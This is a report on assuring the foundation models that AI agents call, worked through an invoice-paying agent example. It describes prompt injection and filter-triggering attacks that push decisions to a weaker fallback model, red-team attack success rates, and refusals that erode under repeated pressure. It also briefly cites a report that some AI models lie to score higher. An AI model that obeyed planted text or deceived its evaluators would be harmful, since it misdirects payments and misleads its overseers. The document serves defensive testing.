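# Assuring the foundation models that AI agents call as components

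## Foundation models as parts of an AI agent

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that many different products can use. An AI agent is software in which one or more foundation models plan and take actions over several steps by calling other software, for example to look up a database record, send an email or transfer money. Companies that build agents rarely train the models themselves. They buy access from other companies, usually over a network. Nearly all the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents, rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

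A company that builds an agent this way is responsible for what the whole agent does, but most of the test results it can get describe individual models. Assurance means providing justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. For agents, much of that work is using results about individual models to justify a claim about the whole agent.

### How an agent uses a model

A language model on its own produces text. The code and prompts around it, which engineers call the scaffold, turn that text into actions. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema that specifies the fields a request must contain. The model replies either with ordinary text or with a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and fills in its fields. If the reply is a tool call, the scaffold runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation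 and sends the conversation back to the model, which proposes the next step. The loop ends when the model returns something other than a tool call, such as a final answer or a refusal.

According to *How tool use works*, an Anthropic guide for developers who build on Claude models, the model never runs anything on its own. It also never receives the code behind a developer's own tools, only the schema and the results. The developer decides which operations exist and the structure of each request, and the model decides when to make a request and what values to put in it. A schema can therefore require the account field of a payment request to hold a number in the right format, but it cannot ensure that the number is the right one.

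Some tools run outside the scaffold. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and one request may trigger several searches before the scaffold receives any reply. The scaffold can stop a bad tool call before it takes effect only if its own code executes the call.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists instructions, memory, protocols for communicating with tools and other agents, access controls and logs among an agent's other parts. It also describes typical errors, in which a model calls a tool that does not exist, calls the wrong tool, or calls the right tool with the wrong input. Because each result feeds the next step, one error can grow. In IMDA's example, a model invents an inventory figure, and later steps order far too much stock or too little.

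### Roles and parties

A component model is any foundation model that an agent calls. A planner chooses the next step, a reader turns documents into data that the planner can use, and a reviewer checks another model's output before that output takes effect. Microsoft (2026) has announced a feature for its Copilot research assistant in which a GPT model drafts an answer and a Claude model reviews it for accuracy and citations. In one of IMDA's case studies, the Singaporean bank OCBC uses separate agents for extraction, drafting and checking when it prepares memos on the source of clients' wealth, and people give final approval.

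A filter determines whether a request or an answer may pass. Filters are often smaller models, and the company that sells the main model may run them itself, beyond the buyer's control. Anthropic runs filters that it calls classifiers. When one declines a request, a fallback model can answer instead. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the developer has to switch this on, and can either name up to three fallback models or accept the company's default routing. The response names the model that answered. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. These safeguards sent queries on some topics to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

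Each component model involves at least two parties and often three. The model provider trains the model and releases it or sells access to it. The host owns or rents the computers that run it. The integrator builds the agent and answers for the result. The provider and host may be the same company or different ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as routes to Fable 5 besides Anthropic's own service. Providers of open-weight models separate the roles further by publishing the trained parameters (the weights), so that anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. IMDA distinguishes more roles, with separate ones for tool suppliers, companies that build agents and organisations that deploy them, and notes that one organisation may hold several roles at once.

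### Claims, evidence and safety cases

The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2025) defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. A claim is a true-or-false statement about an unambiguously defined property. It sets limits on the property's value and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "The agent is reliable" does not qualify as a claim because nothing could show it to be false. Evidence is the data used to support a claim, such as test results, inspections or audits, and an argument explains why that data bears on the claim.

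A safety case combines these pieces. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given operational context. It has objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope, and it assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The objective has to concern an outcome, so it isn't enough to show that a team used the best available tests. The safety case must also explain why passing those tests makes an unacceptable outcome unlikely enough. Nuclear power and aviation have long used the method. Critics argue that a good safety case is so hard to write and review that the document can create false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective. They write for developers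 of the most capable models, but the method suits an integrator just as well, because an integrator also has to justify one system in one setting.

Model-level evidence is evidence about a model gathered outside the agent that will use it, such as a benchmark score or a provider's report on how often the model refuses harmful requests. A system-level claim concerns what the whole agent does in its real setting. The standard defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour that the individual parts do not. If an agent pays invoices, for example, its rate of wrong payments is a property of the whole agent and not of any component model, so no test of a single model can measure it directly. Engineers can link the two levels with contracts, which are statements that a component guarantees certain behaviour if certain assumptions hold, but someone has to show that those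 assumptions hold inside the agent.

### Why a bought model is harder to assure than bought software

An integrator has no complete standard of correct behaviour to test a foundation model against, so it must build a partial one for its own task. The vendor of a program library that adds sales tax can state what the library returns for every valid amount and tax rate, and a tester can compare the results with that statement. Nobody can write an equivalent statement for a foundation model, because its documentation specifies the form of requests and replies but not which reply will come.

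The integrator also cannot inspect how the model works. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights and may withhold the model's reasoning too. Fable 5, for example, never returns its raw reasoning, only a summary or, by default, an empty field. With open weights, an integrator can store the file and be sure that it has not changed, which is valuable, but cannot tell from reading billions of numbers what the model will do with a particular invoice.

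The model can also change while the integrator's own code stays the same. The US government put export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after it went on sale. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. An integrator that had tested its agent in the first three days would have returned to the same model name with a different filter, and probably a different share of answers from Opus 4.8.

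Much ordinary software has some of these traits. For example, vendors keep their source code secret and update online services without asking customers. A bought model is more troublesome because it has these traits all at once. When an online tax service changes, the buyer can run the old tests against the old specification to see whether anything broke, but the buyer of a model has only its own partial tests. The standard's vocabulary is of limited help here because its scope excludes the assurance of services operated on an ongoing basis, which include models accessed over a network.

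### An agent that pays invoices

Software companies already sell agents for accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. SAP's *Autonomous Finance* advertises an assistant that triggers payments and verifies suppliers' bank accounts. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, distinguishes preparing a payment from having the authority to send it. It suggests that people may eventually handle only exceptions, such as a supplier that suddenly changes its bank account.

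Consider an integrator that builds such an agent for its own finance department. The agent calls four models:

| Role | Provider | Host | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Provider B, which published the weights of this small model | A hosting company | Turns each invoice into a record of supplier, amount and bank account |
| Planner | Provider A (closed model) | Provider A | Looks up the supplier and proposes a payment |
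| Fallback | Provider A (weaker model) | Provider A | Answers requests that provider A's filter declines |
| Reviewer | Provider C | Provider C | Approves or blocks each proposed payment |

IMDA advises human approval before irreversible actions, including payments. This agent sends money without that approval, so the claim depends entirely on the models and the scaffold.

The system-level claim is that the agent pays fewer than one invoice in 10,000 to a wrong account. To meet the standard's definition, the integrator has to make this claim more precise. A wrong account is any account that does not belong to the supplier the company owes, whether through error or fraud. The integrator might ask for 95% confidence for the coming year, under the present mix of suppliers and languages. If each invoice had the same independent chance of a wrong payment, reaching that confidence by observation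 alone would take about 30,000 consecutive invoices with no wrong payments. A company with 50,000 invoices a year would need about seven months, during which none of the models could change.

For example, a $4,180 invoice from a firm that tests the company's computer security arrives by email as a PDF. A fraudster has intercepted it, replaced the bank account number and added a note about a change of bank.

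The scaffold sends the page to the hosting company, where the reader model produces the record. On a genuine invoice, the reader could cause a wrong payment by misreading a digit or by copying another company's account number from the page. Many account numbers contain check digits, so a few lines of code can catch most misread digits, but a valid account number that belongs to someone else passes this check. On this invoice, the reader copies the forged number exactly, and a benchmark would score the output as correct. But the record has no field for notes, so it omits the news about the change of bank.

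Next the planner receives the record and calls a tool that looks up the supplier. The scaffold runs the search and returns the account on file, which differs from the one on the invoice. The planner should pass the invoice to a person, but it could instead treat the invoice as the more recent source and propose a payment to the new account. With other invoices, it might retrieve a different supplier with a similar name or skip the lookup.

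The fallback model may make the decision instead of the planner. The invoice is for "exploit development" against the company's web shop, so provider A's filter could wrongly treat the request as one for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic warns that harmless security work can trigger its own classifier for cyber harm. The filter would then pass the decision to the fallback model, which may be more likely to overlook that the accounts differ. Even if only one invoice in 100 went to the fallback model and it misdirected only one in 100 of those, these cases alone would use up the whole allowance of one in 10,000, unless the reviewer caught some of them.

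The scaffold holds the proposed payment and sends it to provider C's model for review. The reviewer can contribute to a wrong payment only by approving one, and whether it does depends partly on what the scaffold shows it. If it receives the reader's record and the proposed payment but not the supplier file, the account numbers match and nothing indicates an error. Blocking a correct payment would delay the supplier's money but would not affect the claim. An agent that paid nobody would also satisfy the claim, so in practice an integrator would add a second claim about paying on time.

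The reviewer approves, the scaffold runs the payment tool, and the bank sends $4,180 to the fraudster. This bank, unlike some, does not check whether the account owner's name matches the supplier's. The planner receives confirmation that the transfer succeeded and marks the invoice as paid. Nobody at the company records the payment as wrong until the security firm sends a reminder some weeks later.

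## Establishing which model the agent is calling

A test result is evidence about the model that the tester called. If the agent later calls a different model, the result may no longer support any claim about the agent. The name in the request isn't enough to establish which model the agent is calling, because a provider or host can change almost everything behind a name without changing the name.

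### What has to match

A model's answers depend on how the host runs it as well as on its weights. The host chooses the numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Using fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory and money but rounds the numbers. The host's software then combines the conversation and the list of tools into one long text, following a chat template that the model learned in training. The host may also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer never sees.

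The model uses this text to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to its sampling settings. For example, a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and a repetition penalty makes a token less likely once it has appeared. Filters around this process can decline a request, and routing can send it to another model.

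Under a strict definition, two models are the same only if their version, weights, precision, serving software, hidden prompt, sampling settings, filters and routing all match. The host must also match, because it decides most of the others. Few integrators could check all of this, and some differences are harmless. Under a more practical definition, two models are the same for a given claim if the integrator has evidence that the remaining differences cannot change the result by more than the claim allows. Two models could then be the same for drafting emails but different for paying invoices.

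The claim matters because running a model at lower precision can make it less accurate. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five open-weight models with copies stored in 8 bits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% at full precision and 77.84% in 8 bits. Llama-3-8B lost more on a mathematics benchmark, falling from about 20% to 15%. Most of the other differences were small. But a drop of a third of a percentage point means 33 fewer correct answers in 10,000, and the invoice agent may send only one payment in 10,000 to a wrong account. Copying an account number is easier than answering an exam question, so the reader model might lose much less accuracy. Only a test on invoices, at the precision the host actually uses, would show how much it loses.

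### One model on several hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, which other companies also host. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* reports that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. Moonshot released a public benchmark that emphasizes tool calls so that customers could compare hosts. With a later model, it published reference scores from its own service, including 91.0 on a test of reading text in images, and *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that releasing weights is not enough on its own. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it gains when customers distrust other hosts, but anyone can rerun the benchmark.

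Chat templates are one cause of such differences. Many hosts run models with a program called vLLM, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to choose copies of Kimi K2 whose templates date from after a particular fix. Two hosts can therefore run identical weights and get different tool calls. The software developer Simon Willison considers tool calling especially fragile for this reason, and adds that even a host's stated precision does not predict how well its copy will perform. If the invoice agent's reader returns its record as a tool call, an outdated template at the hosting company could garble the record even though the weights are the ones the integrator tested.

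Providers also make mistakes with their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes worse answers in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic announced on September 12, in its incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That is a fair answer to an accusation of cheating, but an integrator's customers would still have received the worse answers.

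The fault can also lie outside the model. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the causes were three unrelated changes to the product around the model. Each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so users reported very different symptoms.

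### When the provider switches models on purpose

Models with the same weights can perform differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer filters and is offered only to vetted partners. Fable 5 scores close to Mythos 5 on tasks that do not trigger its filters, and close to the weaker Opus 4.8 on tasks that do. Its average score therefore depends on the share of test questions that trigger a filter, which may be quite different from the share in an integrator's own traffic.

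Anthropic tells customers about these switches, but at launch it had also planned to weaken the model in some cases without telling them. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer requests about building the most advanced language models, but Anthropic would make it less effective. The company might alter the prompt, add a small amount of extra training, or use steering vectors, which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

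Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and apologised for having chosen the faster, invisible kind. The invisible version would have affected almost nobody who pays invoices. But the response would still have correctly named Fable 5, so a customer's logs would not have shown the weakening. Customers found out because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document.

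Visible switching is easier to handle, provided that the scaffold records it. Anthropic names the model that answered and usually marks the point where one model took over from another. However, for about an hour after a conversation has switched, Anthropic may send later requests straight to the fallback model, and those responses carry no marker. A planner calls its model several times for one invoice, so an integrator that counts only markers would underestimate how much work the fallback model does. The integrator should log the model name in every response. It should also specify a fallback model that it has tested, because Anthropic can change the default at any time.

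Software may behave differently when it reaches the same model through another host. The UK AI Security Institute's testing program, Inspect, records which model produced each answer, but the institute's *Fallbacks* notes that Inspect ignores the fallback setting on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. A request that Opus 4.8 would answer as the fallback on Anthropic's own service could be refused on those platforms.

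Outsiders can also influence the switch. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anyone who sends the company an invoice could therefore try to include wording that triggers a filter, so that the weaker model decides on the payment.

### Testing whether the answers come from the claimed model

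A host might also substitute a cheaper model and keep quiet about it. Cai and colleagues state the auditor's problem formally. For each prompt *x*, the claimed model gives every possible answer *y* a probability, P_claimed(y | x). The service produces answers with probabilities P_served(y | x). If the host is honest, the two distributions are equal for all the prompts that matter to the auditor. If the host sends a random share ρ of requests to a substitute, the customer gets a mixture:

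P_served(y | x) = (1 − ρ) · P_claimed(y | x) + ρ · P_substitute(y | x)

The auditor never observes these distributions, only answers drawn from them. One answer proves very little because either model could have written it.

Simple ways to check which model is answering work badly. When Cai and colleagues asked models about themselves, the models gave their family name and developer, but they gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A hidden system prompt could also make them claim to be another model. Checking whether answers exactly match those from a known copy does not work either, even with randomness turned off. Across 100 prompts, answers from commercial hosts never matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A host can also defeat benchmarks by recognising well-known questions and sending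 only those to the real model.

Statistical tests compare many answers at once. One of them, model equality testing, goes as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, and collects several answers from each.
2. For any two answers, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token. This count measures their similarity.
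3. The auditor adds the average similarity among the service's answers to the average among the copy's answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. The result should be near zero if one model wrote everything.
4. The auditor shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the result, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a gap as large as the real one, the auditor rejects the claim that the models are the same.

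Cai and colleagues used this test to look for 8-bit copies. With smaller models, it detected the copy less than 20% of the time, even when the copy wrote every answer. It did better with larger models, but when the copy wrote only a fifth of the answers, the test did no better than chance. Some services also report the probabilities of the tokens they return, which allow a much more sensitive comparison. In March 2025, however, several large providers, including Anthropic, did not report these probabilities.

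### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for hosts that substitute another model only some of the time. The test has to distinguish them from honest hosts that run the claimed model with different, usually undocumented, settings. It is based on the idea that settings shift all the answers together, while a substitute adds a few answers that look odd for the claimed model at any temperature.

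The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and scores each answer that the service returned. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At each position *t*, the auditor subtracts the surprisal that the model would produce on average, H_t, from the actual surprisal, s_t. The auditor then adds up these differences and divides by the standard deviation to be expected for the whole answer:

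z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here σ_t² is the variance of the surprisal at position *t*. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and at each position the model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%. On average the model would pick the unlikely token once, so an answer with one unlikely token has a *z* of 0. An answer with four has a *z* of about 3.2.

Next the auditor finds the temperature at which the batch's scores add up as close to zero as possible. This removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings. Any answer that still scores above 3 counts as atypical. To set a limit on the number of atypical answers, the auditor generates answers with the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and picks a number that honest batches would exceed at most 5% of the time under any of them. For batches of 200 answers, the limits were between 5 and 8.

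These limits make partial substitution hard to catch. If a host substitutes another model on 10% of 200 requests, about 20 answers come from that model. With a limit of 7, catching the substitution requires at least eight answers to score above 3. Many of the substitute's answers will not score that high, because two good models often write similar answers.

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 ordinary services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, both open-weight models. It wrongly flagged each service in at most 6.9% of audits. To measure detection rates, they mixed real answers from cheaper models with answers from the claimed model. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3.8-27B. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long ones up to 400.

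| Substitute | Answers | 5% of 200 requests | 10% of 200 | 25% of 200 | 10% of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | Short | 29% | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from another host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
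| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

With 10% substitution and 200 requests, the median detection rate across all 16 combinations of substitute and answer length was 99%. An audit of that size cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. When Mei and colleagues calibrated two older tests, including model equality testing, against the same range of honest settings, both detected no substitutions on short answers. The new test's results are good for such a cheap test, except when the substitute is the previous release of the same model, which is also the substitute a host would most easily have available. The experiments did not include a host that was trying to evade the test.

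How API-TAIL treats settings matters to an integrator as much as its detection rates. The Qwen developer's own service penalizes repeated tokens, and API-TAIL flagged it in 27% of audits until the researchers added such penalties to the configurations it counted as honest. One host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Someone looking for substituted models would consider those failures false alarms, but they are useful to an integrator because a hidden prompt can change how the agent behaves. But hosts that stored the weights in only 4 bits passed nearly every audit with short answers.

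API-TAIL requires the weights of the claimed model, so in the invoice agent it could check the reader but not the planner, the fallback or the reviewer. For a closed model, the integrator can at most save answers when it runs its tests and compare later answers with them. This may reveal a change but cannot establish which model the agent was originally calling. Even for the reader, API-TAIL would have difficulty detecting a substitute. The reader returns a record of supplier, amount and account number, which leaves almost no choice of words, so a substitute would mostly return the same text and differ only where one of the two models made a mistake.

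Rare substitution would also go undetected. If a host diverted one request in 100, a batch of 200 would contain about two substituted answers, which is below all of the limits. Yet in the invoice example, substitution at that rate could use up the agent's whole allowance of wrong payments.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation checks the machine instead of relying on statistics. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software and weights in this area and signs it. The customer compares the fingerprint with a published one. If even one parameter differs, the fingerprints will not match, so a copy with slightly rounded weights would fail the check.

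Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support this, and the slowdown seems modest. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one such chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by about 3% and delayed the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. But hosts have to offer it, and customers need published fingerprints and serving software they can inspect. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

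A closed provider could in principle publish a fingerprint without publishing the weights. An integrator would then know that the planner is still the model it tested, which is most of what it needs. But a fingerprint covers only what is inside the protected area. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 included altering prompts, which would leave the weights unchanged. To rule out such changes, the provider would have to put its filters, prompts and routing inside the protected area too, and the integrator would have to check that every answer came from there.

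Neither attestation nor a statistical test can show that the model does its job well. The agent in the invoice example paid the fraudster, yet each model could have been the one the integrator had chosen and tested.

### Changes over time

Providers commonly offer both pinned model names, which each refer to one release, and aliases, which point to the provider's currently preferred release and move when a new one comes out. An agent that has to support a claim should use pinned names. It should also log the exact identifier the provider returns, since some fields in a response may only repeat what the customer sent.

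Pinning a model version keeps its weights fixed, but the provider can still change its filters. In 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguard for AI development within days of the June launch, its cybersecurity filter on July 1 and its biology filter on August 6. The August change reached Anthropic's own platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so the same model name had different filters on different hosts. The model that receives blocked biology requests also changed. It is now Opus 5, according to Anthropic's account of the biology filter.

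Providers also retire pinned models. An integrator with open weights can keep the file and find another host. An integrator using a closed model has to test a successor before the shutdown, which may come without notice. The export controls on Fable 5 took effect immediately, so customers without a tested replacement had to stop or improvise.

Singapore's framework for AI agents, published by IMDA, recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a review, including updates to a model or tool, a shift in the business, worse performance and new regulation. The depth of the review should depend on the risk. A small edit to a prompt may need only a light check, a model update may need a full review, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for a new risk assessment at once. This advice is sensible, but a model update can trigger a review only if somebody knows about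 it. When a model changes without notice, the integrator has to rely on continuous testing, which IMDA also recommends, to detect worse performance and trigger the review.

The framework leaves open which tests to repeat. For the invoice agent, a reasonable plan might be:

| Change | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|
| New version of the planner | All tests of the planner |
| Reader moves to another host or a lower precision | Accuracy of account numbers and format of the records |
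| Provider A changes its filter | Share of invoices that reach the fallback model |
| Provider A changes the fallback model | All tests of the fallback, especially on invoices that trigger the filter |
| Provider C retires the reviewer | All tests of the replacement, including deliberately wrong payments |

After any of these, the integrator should run the whole agent again on stored invoices, with the payment tool disconnected. It cannot rely on seven months of live payments, since Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards three times within two months of the launch. Replaying 30,000 stored invoices with known correct accounts would take far less time and give equally strong statistical evidence, as long as next year's invoices and frauds resemble the stored ones.

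Replaying a small sample of stored invoices each day can help detect silent changes. If a fault makes the agent misdirect 2% of payments, a random sample of 200 invoices has a 98% chance of exposing it on the first day. But if the error rate rises only from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, ten times what the claim allows, the same sample has an 18% chance of containing a wrong payment.

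## What to check in each model

An agent can call exactly the model the integrator chose and still fail because the model performs its task poorly. Providers and outside testers publish scores for many properties of models, but most of those properties have little to do with whether an agent sends a payment to the right account. The integrator has to work out which properties of each model the agent depends on and how far to trust measurements of them.

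### Starting from the model's role

A practical method is to list what the agent needs from the model and how the model could fall short, then trace each failure through the agent to see what harm it does. Engineers use this method for machine parts and call it failure mode and effects analysis. A failure is worth testing for if it could do harm and no later step is sure to catch it.

The invoice agent's reader has to return the supplier, amount and account number exactly as printed, because a wrong digit could cause a wrong payment. It cannot send money or email anyone, so it hardly matters whether it would comply with a criminal's request. The planner proposes payments and has to detect when the invoice and the supplier file disagree. The reviewer only approves or blocks payments, and the dangerous failure is approving a wrong one. The fallback does the planner's job, so it needs the same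 tests.

### Accuracy and correct tool calls

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the output is correct, and what counts as correct should depend on the model's role. A record with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, so a per-character score is misleading. A model that reads 99.9% of characters correctly will still make a mistake in about one in 50 account numbers of 20 characters.

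The integrator should separately measure the share of wrong payments the reviewer blocks and the share of correct payments it delays. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because if one proposed payment in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. The tester has to make up some wrong payments to have enough for the test.

Tests of tool calls should count wrong tools, wrong values, and calls the model should not have made at all. Tool calls are often easier to grade than prose because code can compare each call with a known answer.

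Published scores vary so much between tasks that none can replace a test on invoices. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models answer 96% to 98% of elementary questions correctly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tests agents on freelance projects, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best models do passable work on about a fifth of them. A year earlier, the best agent did passable work on 2.5%.

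Answer keys can also be wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, lists 107 that all twelve tested models missed. One question refers to a figure missing from the dataset. In another, every model chose the same answer, but the key gives a different one. No independent clinician reviewed the 107, so some may just be hard. An integrator's own test set can have the same problem. If the "correct" accounts come from past payments, any fraud that nobody noticed becomes part of the answer key. Even one such invoice matters when testing a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000.

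Models may also have been trained on public test questions. *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese financial benchmark, draws on the latest certification exams so that its makers can keep updating it. An integrator's stored invoices are even better test material, as long as no provider has trained on them.

Poorly simulated tools can make a model look worse than it is. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission jointly tested agents, about 30% of harmless tasks in English failed in execution. Some of these failures came from the test itself. For example, a simulated search tool for the software platform GitHub did not accept GitHub's usual syntax, which the agents kept using. Tests of the invoice agent's planner should therefore use the real tool definitions.

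### Consistency over repeated trials

Models draw their words at random, so the same invoice can produce a correct payment on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Suppose a model answers a particular question correctly with probability *p*, independently each time. Testers use two measures for *k* tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  (at least one try is correct)

pass^k = p^k  (every try is correct)

If each try independently succeeds with probability *p* = 90%, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds (pass@4) is 99.99%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is about 66%. Pass@k suits tasks in which someone can pick the best attempt, such as searching for a mathematical proof. An agent that pays invoices needs a high pass^k because every payment has to be correct.

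Kelly and colleagues built their benchmark to measure the difference between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. It has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants, all easy for people. In one example, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Of the 18 models they tested, the top five got every group right when one success was enough, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

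The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries. The models also had no tools. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Models could have the same problem with scanned invoices.

Smaller models tend to be less consistent, and the invoice agent's reader is a small model. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests how well agents identify changes in land from satellite images, ran each model three times on 226 questions. The table gives some of the results, with the first column calculated from the published counts.

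| Model | Average accuracy | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Wrong all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% | 6% | 9% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 81% | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 31% | 19% | 23% | 57% |

Qwen 3.7 Flash gave mixed results much less often than GPT-6 Luna, but only because it was reliably wrong on more than half the questions. A consistency score is therefore of little use without an accuracy score.

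The joint government exercise also tested two models on hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task. On the easier of two benchmarks, one model had mixed results on 49% of the tasks, solving them in some attempts and failing in others, and the other had mixed results on 57%. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so an integrator with a limited budget would probably learn more from testing twice as many invoices five times each than from testing each invoice ten times.

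Repetition also shows what kind of fix might work. If the reader misreads a digit at random, the scaffold can have it read each invoice twice and send any disagreement to a person. If the reader always takes the wrong number from one supplier's layout, the two readings will agree and the error will go undetected. The integrator would then need a different reader or a rule for that supplier.

### Hostile text in documents

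An agent reads text written by outsiders, and some of it may contain instructions aimed at the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection. To test for it, they plant instructions in documents, web pages or tool results and count how often the agent follows them. The agent should ignore them and carry on with the user's task.

Models differ widely in how well they resist attack. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public set of 17 benchmarks called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, published by iAfrica, reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models generally did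 worse, which matters for the invoice agent because its reader is an open-weight model that processes every invoice first.

The number of attempts has a large effect on the score. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attempts would mean about 0.16% per attempt and about 21% within 150. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failure and reuse what works. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Attacks caused violations in 20% to 60% of cases with one attempt, and nearly all succeeded with ten. Those models are now old, but a fraudster can still make repeated attempts by sending more invoices.

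An agent can also pass because the attack was unrealistic. Seah and colleagues found that agents sometimes copied a planted instruction as if it were ordinary text. These agents passed because they did nothing harmful, but the test did not show that they would resist a more natural-looking instruction.

These tests also don't cover ordinary lies. In the invoice example, the fraudster's note about a change of bank contains no instruction to the model, so an agent that ignores every planted command could still believe it. The integrator needs forged invoices in its own test set, including some with a plausible explanation for the new account.

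### Refusal of harmful tasks

Refusal tests measure how many harmful requests a model declines. In the joint exercise, an agent passed a malicious task only if it refused outright, and completing part of the task counted as a failure. Across all tasks and languages, the larger of the two models tested passed about 46% and the smaller about 23%. But these averages also cover hostile text and ambiguous requests, so they are a poor measure of refusal. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for different situations.

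A model that declines a request once may comply if the user keeps asking. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so tests with a single request can make a model look safer than it is.

In an accounts department, the planner is more likely to get a request from a dishonest employee to pay an invented supplier, or to split an invoice so that each half stays below an approval limit, than a request about chemical weapons. General refusal benchmarks may not cover this kind of fraud, so the integrator should write its own test cases.

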